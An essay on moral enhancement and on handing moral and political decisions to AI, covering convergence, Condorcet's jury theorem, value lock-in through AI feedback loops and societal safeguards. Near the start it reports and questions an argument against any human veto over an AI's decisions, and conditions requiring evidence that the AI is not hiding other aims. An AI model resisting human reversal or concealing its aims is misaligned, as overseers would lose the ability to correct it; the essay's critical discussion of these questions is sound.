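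The essay sets conditions for handing over power to an AI. There must be strong evidence that the AI isn't hiding other aims. It must be good at moral philosophy, far more intelligent than people, and willing to revise its values, but not without good reason. It should also have proved itself on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Surveys of professional philosophers could help test its philosophical ability. These conditions mostly concern how the AI thinks, so the approach resembles indirect enhancement, applied to the AI instead of to people. But Bentham's Bulldog also wants the AI to be compassionate and honourable, traits that are as open to dispute as altruism.

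If there are no objective moral truths, the AI is supposed to find a compromise between the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up wanting the greatest total happiness, that view would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. The AI would need to know what ideal reflection is, which again raises the problem of choosing between wiser Annas.

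An obvious objection to handing decisions to AIs is that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to electing representatives, and doubts that having a say matters much apart from its effect on the quality of the decisions. AIs may also have interests of their own, in which case denying them political rights could disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. As a compromise, humans could keep control of the solar system and let AIs decide what happens further away. That would protect Anna's savings, at least if the AIs respected the agreement.

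People would also lose a check on mistakes. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an early handover should ideally be reversible through some legal process, but also argues against a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because people would want their power back when they thought the AI was making a terrible mistake, and the chess comparison implies that they would usually be wrong. A beginner can at least see who won the chess game, but if the AI tells people to give up something they value for reasons they can't follow, they may have no comparable way to tell whether it was right.

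The essay suggests handing over power only when AIs from several companies agree on a plan. This would make it harder for one company to secretly build its own interests into the plan. It would protect less well against an error that all the companies share, perhaps because they trained their AIs on much the same writing.

### Who judges, and what people can undo

| | Who makes the moral judgement | What the designers have to assume | What people can undo |
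|---|---|---|---|
| Improving capacities | The people themselves | Which abilities make judgement better | They can reject the conclusions and criticise the lessons |
| Extrapolating volition | Simulated, wiser people | How to idealise people and combine their wishes | The AI should change its rules if people object or predictably would |
| The God Machine | Whoever writes the lists | Which acts are bad enough to block | Borderline entries, but not the permanent ones |
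| Handing over decisions | The AI | How to recognise good moral thinking | Whatever the AI still allows them to reverse |

All the alternatives rely on some moral conclusions, but the God Machine's are explicit. An assembly can debate whether torture belongs on the list of forbidden acts, but would find it much harder to debate how vividly a simulated Anna should imagine hunger, although that choice could decide what happens to far more people. A short list may therefore be easier to control than a procedure that supposedly leaves every question open, as long as the assembly can change the list. Ordinary criminal law already works roughly like this, and lawbreakers can still argue that the law is wrong.

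The right-hand column also depends on people's abilities. Yudkowsky writes that if we scream, the rules change, but people scream only about what they notice. Someone who had left moral questions to an AI for thirty years might not notice much. Even deciding whether an AI met the conditions for a handover would require people to follow an unfamiliar moral argument, look for what it left out, and resist agreeing just because the AI was cleverer. So a council that wanted to hand over its decisions would still have good reason to pay for the hundred hours of lessons first.

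## Disagreement and value lock-in across a whole society

Suppose a superintelligence teaches the hundred hours of lessons to every adult in the town. Five years later, 950 of the 1,000, including Anna, accept the duty to distant strangers that she used to deny. A course with a slant that nobody noticed could have produced the same result, so the council can't tell from this agreement alone whether the town has seen the truth.

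### What agreement is evidence of

Moral agreement counts for more when people have reached it by different routes. If everyone in a town sets their watch by the church clock, the watches will all show the same time even if the clock is wrong. But if some people use the church clock, some the radio and some a sundial, and the watches still match, they are probably about right.

Philosophers disagree about whether growing moral agreement is evidence of objective moral truth. Michael Smith and Michael Huemer, who believe in such truths, point out that people have come to agree about matters that once divided them, such as slavery. Huemer thinks the simplest explanation of abolition is that slavery was unjust. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, replies that people also come to agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. A gifted speaker can persuade them with a bad argument,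 they may be afraid to stand out, or they may belong to a minority that lacks the means to preserve its views. In a 1936 experiment that Hassan cites, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light that seemed to move. Their descriptions differed widely at first, but became more alike once they had to give them in front of a group. Anyone who wants to use the end of slavery as evidence of moral truth therefore has to find out why people changed their minds.

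Unlike historians, the town can run experiments. The council could randomly assign people to enhancers with different designers and methods. If all the groups came to accept the duty, no single course could explain the agreement.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, did something similar with two chatbots, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from overall results. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone, and the two groups had almost identical leanings. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and judged them again. The group with the rule-based chatbot leaned 0.9 standard deviations more towards rules than the other group, which leaned about 1 standard deviation more towards results. Two weeks after that, when everyone judged the dilemmas alone again, the gaps were still about 0.5 and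 0.7. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to opinions about public policy.

Comparing the groups shows that the direction in which people's opinions moved depended on the chatbot. Someone who had watched only one group would have seen people move in the same direction after a long, reasoned discussion, and might have been impressed. Because people were randomly assigned to opposite chatbots, regression to the mean, a problem in the Hong Kong experiment, can't explain the gap between the groups. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. That may be true, but people can also internalise a mistake, so the council shouldn't be reassured just because the town's new opinion lasts.

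In an easier test, the enhancer could teach consenting volunteers one argument that the council knows is invalid, and the council could count how many of them notice the error. If hardly anyone did, their agreement about strangers wouldn't mean much. If most people did, they were at least not accepting whatever the enhancer taught them, though a bad argument is easier to spot than a one-sided choice of examples.

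### Would wiser people agree?

The council should also be less suspicious if well-informed, reflective people would agree anyway. One reason to expect agreement is that people with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom. Another is that many moral disputes are partly about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and a superintelligence could settle many of those.

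William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people's present agreement isn't enough to show that they will agree in the future. Almost everyone wants health and wealth because they are useful for almost any purpose, but once technology has provided plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be a state of bliss with hardly any wishes, which would seem a poor life to someone who thinks living well means getting what one wants. Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign against it by the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

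MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction puts them far apart. If reflection is like a random walk, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them, on average, ten times as far apart.

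But this picture assumes that nothing draws the walkers together, and the optimists dispute this. Even a weak pull towards the truth can offset a lot of random wandering. Suppose someone takes 10,000 one-metre steps along a line, each at random to the left or right. They will typically end up about 100 metres from where they started. If good arguments also bring them one hundredth of the way back towards the truth before each step, they will typically be about 7 metres from it, however long they walk.

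MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would be drawn strongly enough towards a shared moral view, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the right view may be so strange and demanding that people refuse to learn it, or learn it but don't act on it. If there aren't, shared human preferences leave too many moral questions open. For example, two utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them.

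In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) summarised the argument for readers. One reader objected that convergence doesn't need everybody to look for the truth. The reader argued that most people follow the ethics of polite society, but a few really want to know what is right, and their influence could change the views of the rest over many generations. Moorhouse replied that catchy views may spread better than true ones. The reader answered that this would defeat the influence of the few only if true views were less catchy than false ones, not if catchiness were unrelated to truth.

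The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because MacAskill and Moorhouse set a high standard. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future. The townspeople could agree that they owe starving strangers something without agreeing on how much. It wouldn't be very surprising if 950 reflective people accepted some duty. But if all 950 said the duty was exactly a tenth of their income, the council should check whether the course had given them that answer.

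MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in compromise. Groups with different values could give each other what each cares about most. For example, environmentalists could look after the Earth while people who want as many happy lives as possible settled distant galaxies. The possibility of compromise is a reason to preserve disagreement even apart from Mill's point about correcting mistakes, because a minority can't bargain if it no longer exists.

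Suppose one moral outlook in ten is right and nobody knows which. If one enhancer gives everyone the same outlook, there is a 10% chance that everyone is right and a 90% chance that nobody is. If ten independent enhancers each shape a tenth of the population, the chance that at least one group is right is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. On average, a tenth of people are right either way, but if a tenth who are right can bargain with the rest, they may achieve much more than a tenth of what they could if everyone agreed with them. But groups can also threaten each other, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of the future.

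### A hundred and one judges

A result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how much a society can lose when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only if at least 51 people are wrong at once.

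Now suppose an enhancement makes each person right 70% of the time but gives everyone the same blind spots, so they are all wrong at the same time. The majority is then right only 70% of the time, because 101 identical votes contain no more information than one. Each person has improved, but the group makes about fifteen times as many mistakes. Anna would still be better off with the enhancement for decisions she makes alone, such as what to do with her savings.

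Few enhancements would make everyone err together all the time. If the enhanced people's mistakes stayed independent, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Now suppose shared blind spots determine everyone's vote on one question in fifteen, and people judge independently on the rest. If the group is right 70% of the time on the questions affected by blind spots, the majority is right about 98% of the time overall, the same as before the enhancement. If blind spots determine the vote on more than about one question in fifteen, the group would have done better without the enhancement.

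The example makes the unenhanced voters look more reliable than they would be, because their mistakes would not really be independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who have never met can make the same mistakes because they share evidence, a language or even an overheated room. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent opinions?* (2013) distinguishes four versions of independence, depending on what causes people's opinions. To know whether a course would help a real town, an enhancer would have to measure how often people there already make the same mistakes.

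The calculation also assumes that the question has a correct answer and that people are right more often than not. Some philosophers would deny that there is a correct answer about what Anna owes to strangers. And if each of the 101 people judged independently and was right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. In a slave society, independent voters might have done no better than that on slavery.

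### How values could become locked in

A society can correct its shared mistakes if somebody eventually notices them. Value lock-in makes this very unlikely. The quickest way to produce lock-in is to implant the same conclusion in everyone and make it hard to give up. This would last only a generation unless children also received the enhancer, but parents who were certain of the conclusion would probably ask for that.

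Improving capacities could have the same result more slowly, without anyone implanting anything, if the people who have taken a course decide whether to run it again. Suppose the council teaches the headmistress's list, with its emphasis on openness, and holds a vote before each new round. Half the town shares her outlook at the start. If each round converts a tenth of those who don't, the share who agree with her rises to 55% after one round and about 83% after ten. After fifty rounds, only two or three of the 1,000 adults disagree. The first vote is very close, but each later vote is easier to win.

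*Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano, 2018) describes how this could happen to one person. Steve thinks violence is wrong and takes a pill to become less aggressive. He now hates violence more, so he wants a stronger pill. Eventually he is willing to sacrifice anything for peace and thinks life on Earth isn't worth the violence it contains. The original Steve would never have taken a pill that led straight to this view.

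Douglas urges caution about such slippery-slope arguments. If someone who has tried a mild change wants a more extreme one, that may be evidence that the extreme one is good. Fabiano replies that it is evidence only if the change has left the person at least as good a judge as before, and Steve's pill has biased him. Douglas's point has more force for a course that improves reasoning, because its graduates may be better judges of whether to continue, and less for a course that mainly changes what people care about.

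The town's figures also hold only if none of the headmistress's supporters ever change their minds. If one in twenty did so in each round, her share would reach about 63% after ten rounds and never exceed two thirds. Lessons that help people criticise the course they have just taken could lead some supporters to change their minds each round, but lessons in trusting the teacher probably wouldn't.

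A society could also become dependent on one adviser just because people keep asking the same AI, without anyone implanting a belief or winning a vote.

### When everyone asks the same AI

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) explains how such dependence could entrench a false belief. An AI learns what people think and passes a summary back to them. Anna treats the summary as a separate opinion, although it partly consists of her own, and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from her increased confidence and passes that on too, so people count the same evidence repeatedly.

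In one mathematical model, people try to estimate a quantity, and each keeps receiving honest but imprecise evidence about it. The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of people, how much an AI trusts each person, and how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means giving the other's opinion as much weight as one's own. If the product is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false answer, however much evidence arrives; if it is lower, the group finds the truth. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to bring the product above 1. Large societies may still avoid settling on a false answer, because people and AIs may give each opinion less weight as the number of people grows. The model leaves out conversations between people, fact-checking, and anything the AI learns from other sources.

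Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy played a person with an opinion from an internet debating forum and consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's opinions. One topic was whether US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her own ideals by not retiring. On this topic, opinions began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly every copy was in the same one. The group ended up near one extreme on all four topics. However, the copies were told how much to trust the authority, received no new evidence, and all came from the same model, so real people would probably be harder to bring together.

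The researchers also looked for signs of this in 837,989 real chats between 167,062 users and two families of OpenAI models over about a year. They measured how varied the users' own messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. The variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards on each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

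Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops happened. Messages to a chatbot also show what people want to discuss, not necessarily what they believe. If users had started to ask mostly about one election, their messages would have become less varied even though they still disagreed about whom to vote for.

Experiments on writing give clearer evidence of cause and effect. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, asked people to write argumentative essays alone or with one of two models. Essays became more alike when people used a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not when they used the version without that training. The similarity came from the model's text, while the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that story ideas from an AI made individual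 stories better but the collection more uniform. These experiments show how public debate could narrow while most people kept their own opinions, because readers see only what writers put in their essays. Neither experiment shows that people's convictions became more alike.

Giving everyone a personal assistant might not solve the problem. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that such an assistant could tie people to their own past values. In their model, the assistant keeps a picture of the user's values, updates it gradually, and pulls the user towards it. Meanwhile, the world changes, and so do the values that would serve people best.

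Suppose the world changes steadily. At each step, the assistant corrects a twentieth of the error in its picture and pulls the user a fifth of the way back towards that picture. The equations imply that the user's values will lag five times as far behind the world as they would without an assistant. If the assistant corrects half the error at each step, they will lag only 1.4 times as far behind. The user may not notice in either case, because in the model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even if both are out of date.

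Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend assistants that adapt quickly. This helps with one danger, but an assistant that immediately adopts its user's values will adopt a cult's values if the user joins one. And the values that best suit a society may not be good, as in a society that depends on slavery. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting one's society can be a moral duty.

### Safeguards for a whole society

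The most obvious safeguard is to have several enhancers instead of one, but enhancers from different companies may not be independent of each other. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with those of a nationally representative sample of American adults. The companies' models differed systematically from each other, but most gave more weight than the public did to the values that liberals emphasise and less to those that conservatives emphasise. Larger and more capable models were further from the public than smaller ones. The models aren't necessarily wrong, since the public may be, but their shared leaning suggests that consulting three of them would often provide the equivalent of only one or two independent opinions. A council could test its advisers' independence by asking them all questions with known answers and seeing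 whether they get the same ones wrong.

Another safeguard is to enhance only half the town at first. The other 500 people would provide a comparison and could still object if something went wrong. The comparison can show that the enhanced half has changed, but not which half is right. How the two halves treat each other also matters. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a society in which people can use an AI that stops them from acting selfishly. The AI makes its users' promises to cooperate believable, so people who cooperate only when others do start cooperating. But selfish people gain more from this than the cooperators do, so cooperators become rarer over the generations and eventually nobody uses the AI.

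This result concerns an AI that restricts what its users can do, whereas people with better judgement might learn whom to avoid. If people in the model can refuse to deal with each other, cooperation sometimes survives. A council that starts by enhancing half the town should therefore let people choose whom they do business with, and watch whether the enhanced half is losing money to the rest.

Reversibility is hard to achieve because a moral change can remove a person's desire to undo it. Fabiano's Steve could have an antidote in his bathroom cabinet and never take it, because he now thinks that becoming more aggressive would be wrong. It would be better for a drug's effects to wear off automatically, so that Steve had to decide about the next dose while he was his old self. The effects of lessons don't wear off, but the council could require two majorities before each new round, one among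 people who have taken the course and one among people who haven't. Converting the people who took the course would then not be enough to secure another round.

This only works if some people haven't taken the course, so it depends on a right to refuse. The people who refuse will probably be those who disagree most with the council, which makes them especially useful as critics. But a legal right isn't enough if every employer in town asks for a certificate, because most people will then take the course anyway. Parents could also refuse on behalf of their children, which would preserve some minority views but give the children no say.

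### Should some conclusions be permanent?

All these safeguards keep moral questions open, but some people think a few questions should be closed. Slavery is the best example. It's hard to see what a society would gain from being able to abandon the belief that slavery is wrong. Someone who could make that belief permanent but declined out of respect for open debate would be risking other people's freedom.

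This is a strong argument, but the exact wording of the belief matters. The amendment that abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 made an exception for convicted criminals, and southern states soon began leasing convicts to mines and plantations. If an enhancer had implanted the amendment word for word in everyone's mind, people might still think the exception was fine. Digital minds may pose a similar problem, since MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that their makers could design them to enjoy servitude and never complain. A permanent belief that nobody may own a human being wouldn't cover these minds, while a broader belief might forbid harmless arrangements.

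Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to stay willing to revise their values unless they have a strong reason to think they have found the right ones. This exception is a problem because anyone who wants to make a belief permanent already thinks they have such a reason.

A society can make a rule very hard to change without altering anybody's mind. Since 1949, Germany's constitution has forbidden any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity. Germans can still argue about what dignity requires, and courts can apply the rule to cases its drafters never imagined. A ban on slavery protected in the same way would give most of the protection of an implanted belief, and people could still notice a bad exception. The ban would be less secure than the implant, because a determined enough majority could overthrow the constitution itself. If that were about to happen, and only an implant could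 keep millions of people from being enslaved, the case for the implant would be very hard to reject.
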